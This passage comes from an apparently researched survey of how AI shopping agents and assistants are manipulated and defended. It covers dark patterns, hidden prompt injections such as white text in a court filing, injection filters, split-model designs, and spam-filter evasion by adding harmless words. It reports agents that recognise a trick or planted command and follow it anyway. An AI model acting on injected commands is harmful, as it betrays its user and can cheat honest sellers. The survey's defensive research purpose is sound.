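Writers can change an article's style quickly. After the March 2026 broadcast, which used ranked lists as its example, the network's main Bilibili accounts published fewer ranked lists. Titles that promised a ranking fell from 50% of placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles that posed or answered a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. Tang and colleagues can't tell whether the network was avoiding detection or its clients wanted something different. Either way, a filter trained on ranked lists would have become less useful.

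Tang and colleagues therefore recommend looking for coordination between accounts, which is harder to hide. Platforms could check for accounts that promote several unrelated clients, copy titles or post about the same client on the same day. Assistants could treat all the pages from a coordinated group as one source, since copied evidence adds little. Assistants would also need to recognize copies on other websites, because most of them reached the network through those copies. The researchers did not test how much these measures would change the answers.

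Coordination does not prove deception. Their rule accepted 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored articles, and honest shops that publish the same press release on launch day could look similar. Merging a group's votes is therefore safer than deleting its pages, because if the group turns out to be honest, its pages lose some influence but their facts remain available.

### The cost to small sellers

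Strict filters can hurt honest publishers, as Martinez warns. If a filter excludes a large brand's own pages, news coverage and independent reviews remain, but a new fryer maker may have only its own website. A lax filter also puts small sellers at a disadvantage, because it favours whoever publishes the most, and small sellers usually can't publish as much as large ones.

GEO Defender treats every GEO rewrite as an attack, even though the rewrites keep the original facts. Li and colleagues accept that optimization and manipulation differ in intent rather than method, and a reranker can't detect intent. If every answer draws on at least one of ten pages, assistants use the average page at least 10% of the time. With GEO Defender, they used the rewritten page only 6.2% of the time. So an honest seller who hired someone to make a page clearer could end up worse off than if they had left it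 alone. The 94.1% figure doesn't measure this harm, because it counts only pages that nobody had rewritten for the test.

Counter-GEO-Bench directly measures the harm to honest rewrites, but its detector also lets through more attacks. Developers should test any filter on clearly written, truthful pages from small sellers and check whether it makes assistants recommend fewer brands.

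## Protecting agents from deceptive website designs

An AI agent that buys an air fryer online has to use the shop's website, where the shop controls every button, default and message. A dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked warranty box, is an interface designed to steer users into choices they did not intend. Designers created dark patterns to trick people, but agents now encounter them too.

### Six kinds of dark pattern

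*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents against six kinds of dark pattern. Three of them use false or pressing information. Urgency invents a deadline or a shortage, social proof suggests that a product is popular, and misdirection uses confusing wording or a prominent button. A message such as "Only 1 left, 23 people are viewing this fryer" may rush a buyer into overlooking a better fryer.

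Sneaking means adding something to a purchase without making it obvious to the buyer. For example, a shop might put a £12 warranty in the basket with a fryer, and the buyer pays for it unless they notice and remove it.

The last two types of deceptive design put obstacles in the way. A shop using obstruction might hide the price of its cheapest fryer until the buyer has clicked through several more pages. Forced action makes an unrelated step, such as opening an account before paying, look compulsory. In the study's tasks, agents could always avoid that step.

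### How often the patterns worked

Cuvin and colleagues tested six agents on 700 tasks involving dark patterns, 600 of them on websites generated by language models and 100 on saved copies of real sites. Each generated task had a control version without the dark pattern. Every agent tried each task ten times, with up to 15 steps per attempt. The researchers recorded separately whether the agent reached the user's goal and whether the dark pattern worked. If an agent bought the fryer the user wanted but also an unwanted warranty, for example, they recorded that it had reached the goal and that the pattern had worked. They also recruited 200 people, who got the same instructions and no warning about dark patterns.

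On the generated tasks, the patterns worked on agents in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts and on people in 31.0%. Without the patterns, the agents completed 98.7% to 100% of the tasks and never produced the unwanted outcome, so the patterns must have caused it. On the real sites, the figures were 55.0% to 71.4% for agents and 33.4% for people. The results on the generated sites varied by type:

| Dark pattern | Worked on the six agents | Worked on people |
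|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | 86–100% | 44% |
| Social proof | 60–94% | 18% |
| Urgency | 50–88% | 23% |
| Sneaking | 50–86% | 55% |
| Forced action | 46–72% | 34% |
| Misdirection | 47–66% | 23% |

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) found no such gap between agents and people. The researchers inserted nine kinds of dark pattern into 55 live consumer websites and gave 313 tasks to five agents. The agents avoided 62.4% to 68.3% of the patterns, and 29 human participants avoided 67.5%. People performed almost the same in both studies, so the difference between the studies is in the agents' results.

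What the patterns promoted may be part of the explanation. Agents and people avoided fake social proof about 93% of the time in *SusBench*, where it could advertise an unrequested extra, such as a free trial. In *DECEPTICON* it could favour one of the products the agent was choosing between, and a popularity message is harder to dismiss when the user has asked for "the best" fryer. Less obvious tricks worked more often in *SusBench*, where agents and people together avoided only 45% of trick wording, 29% of preselected options and 11% of hidden information.

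An agent's input also affects how well it handles ads. Agents that read the page's code as well as a screenshot closed at least 93% of pop-up ads, compared with 66% for agents that used screenshots alone, probably because the code revealed small close buttons. But the screenshot-only agents avoided 84% of disguised ads, compared with 45% to 69% for the others. In some cases, the software had marked out the button for the agent but left out the word "Advertisement" above it.

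### Do more capable models fall for more tricks?

Cuvin and colleagues found that deceptive patterns worked on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 VL 38.5% of the time and on the 72-billion version 73.7% of the time. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for up to 16,384 tokens instead of 256 raised the rate from 37.6% to 71.2%. The paper's appendix gives slightly higher figures for the smaller Qwen model (43.8%) and for Gemini with the 256-token limit (38.5%). The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose only from 67.2% at low reasoning effort to 70.2% at high. The Qwen result is surprising, because a larger Llama model resisted many of the false hints that misled a smaller one.

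The researchers suggest that longer reasoning gives a sales message more chances to influence the decision. In one task, Gemini had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged it to secure "Air Fryer B" before it was gone forever. When limited to 256 reasoning tokens, the model dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose another fryer. With the higher limit, it also closed the pop-up, but later treated the message as a possible sign that the fryer was worthwhile and bought it.

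Another possibility is that weak agents fail before they reach the deceptive pattern, for example by getting lost in the menus and never seeing the warranty in the basket. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of the tasks and fell for the pattern in 38.5% of its attempts. Even if no attempt did both, about half (100 − 11.7 − 38.5 = 49.8%) ended in neither outcome.

The appendix has results for eight further agents, based on about 60 tasks each, that fit this explanation. The last column below leaves out the attempts that achieved nothing:

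| Agent | Pattern worked, all attempts | Attempts with neither outcome | Pattern worked, remaining attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 12B | 23% | 70% | 78% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 23% | 65% | 67% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 42% | 38% | 68% |
| GLM-4.5V | 65% | 10% | 72% |

Across all eight agents, the first column ranges from 23% to 65%, but the last only from 64% to 78%. Assuming that no attempt had both outcomes, the same correction for Gemini gives about 70%, 60% and 73% at its three reasoning limits, so the steady rise disappears. The correction is rough, because a dark pattern can itself make an agent get stuck. It suggests that the larger and smaller models were about equally easy to deceive. Users of the larger models would still end up with more unwanted purchases, because those agents reach the checkout more often.

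### Overlooking, trusting and acting wrongly

Cuvin and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found three common failures. In the first, the agent overlooks the trick. For instance, a shop adds a donation to the basket and the agent pays without mentioning it.

In the second, the agent trusts what the page claims. One shop offered fryer A for $882.90 and fryer B for the same price, supposedly reduced from $1,669.99. The agent chose B because it took the discount as a sign of better value or quality.

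In the third type of failure, the agent recognises the trick but still does the wrong thing. A website asked whether the user opposed not allowing it to share personal information. The agent spotted the double negative, worked out that "oppose not allowing" means "allow", and then answered yes, although its aim was to refuse. This type was the most common among agents with a defence. Agents that follow another model's advice after rating it as harmful behave similarly.

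### How newer models do

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine imitation marketplaces in which exactly one product best met each request. The shops steered agents towards other products with eight methods, including sponsored listings, preselected extras and charges that appeared late. The information in the shops was true, and the agent could find all of it before paying. Across five model families, steering reduced how often agents bought the best product from 78.6% to 17.3%. Robustness improved with newer models, larger models and more reasoning.

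In the general shop with steering, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 almost never bought the best product. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, bought it 51.7% of the time. At high effort, Sol's rate rose to 90.0%.

This measure counts every failed purchase against the agent, so weak agents look easier to steer than they are. In *DECEPTICON*, they look harder to trap than they are. Sol's gain from extra reasoning can't come from being better at shopping in general, though, because even at low effort it bought the best product every time when there was no steering.

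Low-stock and popularity messages alone left Sol's success at 59 of 60 purchases, while sponsored placement alone cut it to 38. Li and colleagues excluded invented shortages, fake discounts and items that a shop adds without the agent's action, so their results don't show whether newer models can resist those tactics.

In a shop with 2,112 products of the requested type, such as fryers or laptops, even Sol at high effort never bought the best one in 50 attempts with steering, compared with 90% of attempts without it. In each of those 50 attempts, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought something acceptable.

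Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, avoided the problem of weak agents by counting only attempts that reached the trap. They compared a one-sentence warning that websites may be untrustworthy with detailed rules, such as checking the basket and the total before paying. The table shows how often three models did something unsafe, first with the warning and then with the rules:

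| Trap | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up offering a discount | 53% → 6% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 41% |
| Pop-up tailored to the user's goal | 83% → 6% | 2% → 0% | 100% → 89% |
| Item added to the basket | 100% → 14% | 100% → 11% | 100% → 27% |
| Total 20% too high | 100% → 88% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 90% |

GPT-5.1 ignored the pop-ups but paid the inflated total every time, even with a rule to check it. It detected the overcharge more often when the total was 50% or 100% too high. An ordinary program that adds up the prices would probably be more reliable than another instruction to the model.

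The rules, which told GPT-5.1 to stop if it found a problem, also reduced the number of tasks it completed. With the added item, it completed 53% of the tasks under the warning but only 9% under the rules. Sometimes it removed the item and carried on, which is what most shoppers would want.

Misleading evidence can change an agent's actions even if the buttons are not deceptive. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) tests this with pairs of tasks that differ only in the chart.

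### Warnings and detectors

Cuvin and colleagues tested two defences against dark patterns on four agents. Describing the patterns in the prompt and telling the agents to avoid them reduced the patterns' average success rate from 74.7% to 62.7%. Adding a second model's warning about the specific pattern on the page reduced it to 46.1%.

The second result is too optimistic because the researchers assumed a perfect detector and always supplied the right warning. The real models they tested as detectors found the pattern in only 63% to 73% of tasks. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, it falls from about 29 percentage points to 19. The test also didn't measure how often the detectors would flag honest pages. False alarms would matter because some warnings were instructions to pick any other item, so the agent could reject the best fryer over an accurate notice that it was nearly sold out.

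Some dark patterns appear only after several steps, so a detector that sees one screenshot can't find them. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, built an agent that works through the whole process of requesting personal data from companies that sell it. The agent detected several kinds of obstruction well, but it had trouble judging how prominent things looked, and security checks stopped it on some sites. The researchers recommend human oversight for official audits.

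### Training on deceptive pages

In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to check each click before the agent makes it. This evaluator takes the page, the task and the position of the proposed click as input. It labels the click legitimate, useless or deceptive, with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and allows only legitimate clicks.

During training, a correct label receives a reward of γ and a wrong one receives a penalty of α × ω × γ. The weight ω is 1 for rejecting a legitimate click and 10 for approving a deceptive one, while α adjusts the penalty for unclear cases. If α is 1 and every click is either legitimate or deceptive, the evaluator maximizes its expected reward by approving a click only when the chance of deception is below 2/13, about 15%. With equal penalties, the cutoff would be 50%. In the experiments, removing the weights raised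 the rate of wrongly approved deceptive clicks from 9.75% to 27.5%.

Zhang and colleagues then turned the evaluator's remaining mistakes into written advice for its prompt. With the full method, the agent UI-TARS fell for a trick in 1.5% of 200 tasks, down from 23.5%, and completed 58.0%, up from 43.5%. A smaller evaluator stopped every deceptive click, but the agent completed only 35.5% of the tasks.

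Without any defence, two weaker agents fell for tricks in only 2% and 4% of tasks. One of them failed about 86.5% of tasks because of useless clicks. The evaluator helped these agents mainly by rejecting such clicks. The deception rates were also low because an agent in this test might never encounter the trap if it clicked the right button first. The tests used static screenshots, so they don't show how well the evaluator would work on a live website.

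### Changing the page before acting

Blocking clicks is a poor remedy when the click itself is right. An agent that has to buy a fryer should press "Checkout", but not while the basket also holds an unwanted warranty. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, describe a program called Veer that fixes the basket first:

1. Work out from the user's original request what the agent may do. Nothing on the website can extend this permission.
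2. Before each action, predict what it would do, given everything already selected or saved.
3. If the result would include something the user didn't authorise, plan the clicks that would remove it and keep the agent's other progress.
4. Make these clicks one at a time, check that each has worked, and make a new plan if one hasn't.
5. Return control to the agent.

They compared Veer with other defences on TrickyArena, a set of imitation websites, using GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker relative of Sol. A safe completion means that the agent finished the task and no dark pattern worked:

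| Defence | One pattern: pattern worked | One pattern: safe completion | Several patterns: a pattern worked | Several patterns: safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 60.2% | 54.4% | 38.2% |
| Description of dark patterns in the prompt | 17.0% | 69.3% | 50.0% | 39.7% |
| Second model flags patterns | 27.3% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 42.6% |
| Written advice from Zhang and colleagues | 34.1% | 56.8% | 64.7% | 27.9% |
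| Veer | 4.5% | 85.2% | 14.7% | 67.6% |

The fourth row leaves out the trained evaluator, so it is not a fair test of the full method. The flagging model performed much worse than in *DECEPTICON*, perhaps because it had to find the patterns itself. With one pattern, Veer's lead over the next-best defence was 14 of 88 tasks. When Yang and colleagues made Veer block bad actions instead of changing the page, safe completions fell from 85.2% to 50.0%.

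They also ran Veer on the shopping traps from Shi and colleagues, and only one of 315 attempts ended in an unwanted outcome. But 41.0% of the purchases went through, partly because two of the seven traps, including the inflated total, have no specified safe way to finish.

Removing a warranty doesn't help an agent that looked only at the sponsored fryers. To address this, Li and colleagues had the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and keep them fixed. They also gave it a tool for checking, before it paid, whether it had searched enough and whether any missing fact could change its choice. Together, these measures raised Sol's success rate from 0% to 80.0% in the shop with 2,112 products, while similar advice in the prompt raised it only to 13.3%. The success rate was 66.7% with the checking tool alone and 6.7% with the written requirements alone.

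In the smaller shop, the same method raised the score of GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-sized model, from 11.7% to 66.7%, but its purchases took 2.6 times as long. Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, reached only 4.2% with the method, and 22.9% after extra training on how to follow it.

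## Keeping instructions apart from information

A shopping agent can get every fact about two air fryers right and still recommend the wrong one. Suppose a user wants the quieter fryer, and a page correctly lists both noise levels but also contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to choose the louder one. If this prompt injection works, the agent recommends the louder fryer even though it has correctly identified the quieter one.

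Checking facts and comparing sources won't stop a model from following a planted instruction, because a command is neither true nor false. Even recognizing the command may not be enough. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) found six cases among 5,200 tests in which a model pointed out a planted instruction and followed it anyway. Persuasive pages that contain no commands need other defences.

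### One sequence of text

Before an agent's model produces anything, a program assembles its input from several parts:

1. the developer's standing instructions, such as "ask before buying anything"
2. descriptions of the tools the model can use
3. the user's request
4. web pages, emails and other material that the tools have fetched.

*Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes how everything the model is given, including the developer's rules and any web pages, becomes a single sequence of tokens. The program usually puts markers between the parts, but these are tokens too. The model learns in training to take account of them, but nothing in its calculations prevents a sentence on a web page from affecting the output as strongly as the developer's rules do.

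Databases once had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed database commands into a web form and a poorly written program pasted them into its own query. Programmers solved it by sending the query and the typed text separately, so the database never runs the text as code. Language models have no separate channel, because instructions and information are both ordinary language. A model also can't ignore every instruction in a document, since the user may have asked it to follow a recipe.

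The security company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison named it that September. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could take over an application without using it, by planting commands in content that the application would later retrieve. Researchers call this indirect injection, to distinguish it from direct injection, in which the attacker types the command to the model.

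### Hidden text in a court filing

In July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit filed a motion with hidden instructions. He used tiny white text on a white background to tell any AI model reading the motion to agree with it and to treat an earlier ruling against him as a mistake. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), the judge noticed odd blank areas while reading the filings on paper. The judge warned the man about hidden text on 31 July, but the man hid more messages, this time jokes, in later filings. On 6 August the judge withdrew the man's permission to file electronically.

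The case is evidence that people try prompt injection in court, but not that it works. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the judge as saying that the court does not use AI to review filings, so the text affected no ruling, though the opposing lawyers might have used AI. The judge also pointed out that Connecticut's new court rule on AI covers unreliable output, such as invented cases, but not tampering with the input. He relied instead on the court's general powers and the duty to be honest with it.

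He found no earlier US decision on such conduct, but Techdirt reports that a Brazilian labour court fined lawyers for it earlier in 2026. Techdirt also describes informal tests by lawyers in which only some AI models detected hidden instructions.

Making the man file on paper also stops him from hiding commands in white text, which doesn't show up in print. An AI assistant could get similar protection by reading only what a person would see on the page. But it would lose some useful information, such as prices that shops store in a page's code for search engines, and it would still read any command the attacker left visible.

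### How common injected pages are

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude news articles and tutorials on the subject. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about eight pages in a million.

The true figure is probably higher, because the search could miss unfamiliar wording, other languages, pages behind a login, and sites that show the text only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues also cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

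Two other search services brought the collection to 15,387 injections. Many came from website owners trying to keep AI systems away from their content, and some had more than one purpose:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
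| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal information | 13 |

People looking at the pages would not have seen about 87% of these injections.

To test the injections, the researchers asked 13 models to summarize 100 of the pages, each supplied in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions 3.9% of the time with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML or a structured snapshot of the page, and 0.2% with the full server response. Small models were the most vulnerable, at 8% with plain text. Plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden, which probably makes the passage look like ordinary content. But the longer formats also look safer than they are, because about a fifth of the HTML tests and a quarter of the full-response tests ended in errors, mostly from input that was too long for the model.

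An agent that opened random web pages would therefore rarely encounter an injection, and would usually ignore one if it did. But an attacker would choose pages that many agents read, such as the reviews of a popular fryer, where a command could reach thousands of shopping agents. The attacker can also test the command on current models before posting it.

### Marking untrusted text

The defence that needs the fewest resources is to put retrieved text between clear markers and tell the model to use it only as information. This takes no training and very little computing power, but it doesn't guarantee protection, because the model still has to interpret that instruction and the attacker's text together.

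Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of such a warning in *SearchInject*, giving two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, 104 sets of search results that each contained an injected page. Neither model clearly obeyed a command even without the warning, so the test can't show whether the warning helps. On 90 clean questions, the warning lowered Qwen's correct answers from 36 to 34 and left Phi's at 47. A fixed warning about manipulated pages did more harm in the tests of GEO Defender, where it made GPT-5.5 use noticeably fewer honest pages.

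### Training models to rank instructions

In April 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's rules rank above the user's requests and both rank above text from anyone else. The training uses examples in which these conflict, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranking source. Zhou and colleagues mention two related methods. StruQ combines training with a structured format for the model's input, and SecAlign trains the model to prefer responses that ignore injected commands.

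Rijo calls this kind of ranking "a preference, not a partition". Training makes the model less likely to obey instructions on a web page, but it can't prevent this for every possible wording. A model that has learned the ranking too rigidly may also refuse harmless requests, such as one to follow the cleaning steps on a manufacturer's page.

AI companies publish test results for their own models, usually in the system cards that accompany a release. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, for Opus 4.8. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*:

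| Model and month in 2026 | Test | Success rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, February | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, February | Within 200 attempts, with added safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, May | Web browser, per attempt, no added safeguards | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8, May | The same, with added safeguards | 0.5% |
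| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Commands in web pages, emails, files and other material | 3.77% |

These rates don't show which model is safest, because the companies used different tasks and attacks. They also measure how often attacks succeeded in tests, not the chance that a real user will suffer one. Results depend heavily on the setting, and Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Direct attacks by the user on Sol succeeded only about 0.05% of the time, far less often than attacks through commands in retrieved material.

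If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% after eight attempts. The actual rate was still slightly below that after 200, so the model must have been easy to fool in some test scenarios and very hard to fool in others.

Anthropic's newer models did better in the browser test. VentureBeat reports that, without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against the later Opus 4.8. The lowest rate was 5.9%, against Mythos Preview, which was not yet on sale. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from September, as significantly more robust than Sol to jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. That doesn't show how well Astra resists commands hidden in web pages.

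### Screening pages before the model reads them

A page can't give the model orders if the model never receives it. The SearchInject filter therefore checks search results before they enter the model's input:

1. A search program finds 100 candidate pages and ranks them.
2. The filter gives each page three scores: its relevance to the question (r), its signs of search manipulation (a), and how much its wording resembles instructions (i).
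3. Logistic regression combines r, a, i and the products a × r and i × r into a risk score between 0 and 1. The products allow a warning sign to count differently on a highly relevant page.
4. The filter works down the ranking, skips every page with a risk score above 0.974, and stops when it has accepted ten.

Zhou and colleagues chose the threshold on a separate set of questions, so that the filter caught as many injected pages as possible while holding back at most 0.5% of clean ones. They then tested it on 300 new questions about a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. For each question they made four injected pages, one from each of four families that used different means to rank highly in the search results. One family, for example, copied most of a relevant abstract. The table shows how often the injected page was among the ten that the filter accepted:

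| Search method | Without the filter | With the filter | Clean pages wrongly held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.59% |
| LSA, which also uses patterns in how words occur together | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.65% |
| Average of the two scores | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.62% |

The filter cut exposure by 83.2% to 83.7%. It barely affected clean search results, because the next page in the ranking replaced each one it held back. Ranking quality fell by at most 0.0018 on a standard 0-to-1 measure.

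Simpler filters did worse. A filter using only the signs of search manipulation left exposure at a similar level, 14.4%, but lowered ranking quality by 0.11. One using only the resemblance to instructions preserved quality fairly well but left exposure at 41.7%. These filters held back different shares of clean pages, so the comparison doesn't show how much the products in step 3 contributed.

Pages that the filter removes can't do harm, but about one injected page in seven still got through, and one may be enough to do harm. The study also can't show how many successful attacks the filter would prevent. In the follow-up with Qwen and Phi, the filter removed 83 of the 104 injected pages, but the models hadn't clearly obeyed any of them.

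On the open web, almost every page that such a filter held back would be clean. If eight pages in a million contain injections and the filter caught all eight, it would also hold back about 6,000 clean pages. Shoppers would rarely notice, but a small seller whose only page was among the 6,000 would disappear from the assistant's answers.

### Why new kinds of page could do better

The same four families of injected pages appeared in the filter's training data and in the test. The test's questions and types of command were new, so it shows that the filter can recognize new types of command on the kinds of page it was trained on. A new family of pages might attract the search program in a way the manipulation score doesn't measure, and its commands might not resemble those in the training data.

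The filter's results varied widely even within the test. With the averaged search scores, it let through 8% of the pages in one family and 23% in another. It let through 15% of injected pages overall, but half of those whose command looked like an ordinary question about sentiment.

Zhou and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 63 to 94 percentage points for the reduction with BM25, but that interval covers only new questions with the same four families. Testing more questions would not show how well the filter works on a new family. It would be better to train the filter on three families and test it on the fourth, repeating this with each family left out in turn. That would still not show what happens when an attacker studies the filter and rewrites a page until it passes.

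### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The strongest defences assume that the model will sometimes obey a page, and limit what can happen when it does. One design divides the work between two models:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but no web pages. It writes a plan, such as "find the noise level and price of each fryer, choose the quietest under £100, and ask the user before paying".
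2. A reading model sees the pages but can't use any tools. For each fryer, it returns only two numbers.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan with those numbers.

A command on a page reaches only the reading model, which can't buy anything or send an email. The command can't add a step to the plan, however it is worded. The program enforces these limits whether or not the model recognizes an attack.

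The page can still change the numbers. If the reading model follows a command to report 40 decibels for a fryer that makes 70, the program will choose the loud fryer. Free text is riskier than numbers because it could carry a command to another model. Web and email addresses are also risky, since a planned step might send information to an attacker's address. The program can reduce this risk by recording where each value came from and asking the user before it sends anything to an address from a web page.

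CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, keeps instructions apart from information. It completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Some tasks don't fit this design. If a user asks an agent to do whatever their landlord's email requests, the email has to influence the agent's actions. The agent can ask the user to approve each action, but people who see many requests may start approving them without reading.

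Developers can also restrict an agent's powers without dividing it in two. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, group prompt injection with "confused deputy" attacks, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its legitimate powers. Willison warned in 2025 about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Microsoft 365 Copilot had all three, and a flaw called EchoLeak, made public that June, let an attacker extract data from it with a single email that the victim didn't have to click on. Removing any one of these features prevents this kind of theft but makes the agent less useful.

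A shopping agent with a £100 spending limit and one permitted delivery address can't lose more than £100 to an injection or send the fryer to a thief. But an injection can still influence which of two permitted fryers it buys. Rijo describes StakeBench, a June 2026 benchmark in which indirect injections succeeded against two web agents between 42% and 68% of the time. In some cases the shopper still got an acceptable recommendation, but a competing seller was harmed.

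## Testing a filter against an opponent who adapts

Zhou and colleagues finalized their injected pages before testing their filter, but real attackers can see which of their pages or messages get through and change the ones that don't. A filter's score on past data measures only how well it handles material that people wrote to get past earlier filters or wrote when there was no filter.

An opponent who adapts poses a different problem from ordinary distribution shift. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out in *Adversarial Classification* that methods for coping with drift allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier. New slang would appear in emails whatever the filter did, but a spammer might stop writing "free" because the filter treats it as a sign of spam.

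### How harmless words hide spam

Naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the early 2000s, gives each word a weight:

weight = ln(share of spam containing the word / share of genuine mail containing it).

The filter adds the weights to the logarithm of the prior odds and blocks the email if the total is above a threshold. It is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently within each class.

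Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the prior odds add ln(1) = 0. An email offers a free air fryer as a prize, and the spammer adds a line at the bottom about a meeting on Thursday. (A full version would also count the words that are absent.)

| Word | Share of spam | Share of genuine mail | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 8% | 0.4% | +3.00 |
| free | 30% | 6% | +1.61 |
| click | 24% | 6% | +1.39 |
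| meeting | 1% | 8% | −2.08 |
| attached | 2% | 10% | −1.61 |
| Thursday | 1% | 5% | −1.61 |
| regards | 4% | 12% | −1.10 |

The first three words add up to 5.99, which means odds of 400 to 1 that the email is spam. The other four lower the total to −0.41, which means a 40% probability of spam. With a threshold of zero, the email now gets through, although the offer and the link haven't changed.

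A filter that is more cautious about blocking email is easier to evade. If the provider blocks only emails that are at least 99% likely to be spam, the threshold is ln(99) ≈ 4.60, and "meeting" alone brings the total below the threshold. Providers have good reason to be cautious, since losing a genuine email usually does more harm than letting one piece of spam through.

### Early experiments with adaptive spammers

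Dalvi and colleagues tested a naive Bayes spam filter on 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. It missed 94 of the spam messages. They then simulated a spammer who knew the filter's weights and could add up to 20 words to each message, and the filter missed all 481.

The remedy was a filter that takes the spammer's likely changes into account. For each incoming message, it calculates which spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one at the lowest cost, and adds their probabilities to the chance that the message is spam. This filter missed 93 of the altered messages and blocked no genuine ones. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, naive Bayes missed 408 messages and the new filter missed 164.

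The new filter had an unrealistic advantage, because it was designed with full information about the spammer's method while the spammer didn't know the filter had changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep responding, the two sides never reached a stable outcome. Harmless words became signs of spam when the spammer overused them, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later they looked harmless again.

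A spammer doesn't need to know the weights. In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained naive Bayes and logistic regression on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They set both filters to flag 10% of genuine mail, a high rate that partly reflects users' labelling errors. They then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through:

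| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes detection easier | Makes detection easier |
| Words more common in ordinary text than in spam | 112 | 149 |
| Any words that work in about 3,000–4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| The best words from about 62,000–69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Adding random words backfired because spammers had already used them in so many messages. Logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in the ordinary test on past data, but a spammer who could send test messages needed far fewer words to evade logistic regression.

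Keeping the filter secret offers limited protection. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied filters that add up weights for yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present. They proved that an attacker can efficiently find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker can do this without reconstructing the whole filter, even though finding out whether a particular feature has any influence can be computationally infeasible.

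Frequent retraining was the only effective defence Lowd and Meek found. The added words had reduced the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and 99.9%. After the filters trained on examples of the attack, they blocked about as much spam as they had originally. But the simulated spammer kept using the old word lists, so the result depends on developers retraining the filter faster than spammers find new words. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a toolkit that lets spammers automatically rewrite blocked messages until they get through.

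### How large mail providers filter now

Large providers still analyse text, but they also use evidence that a spammer can't change by editing the message. Kumaran's *Understanding Gmail’s spam filters* lists the sender's IP address and domain, whether bulk senders have authenticated their mail, and user feedback.

Under Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts must use three authentication standards. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain. DKIM adds a digital signature that shows whether someone has altered the message. DMARC checks that the domain in the visible "From" address matches the domain that passed SPF or DKIM. Google began enforcing the rules more strictly in November 2025. Outlook.com has required all three standards from high-volume senders since May 2025, according to Microsoft's *Policies,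 Practices, and Guidelines*.

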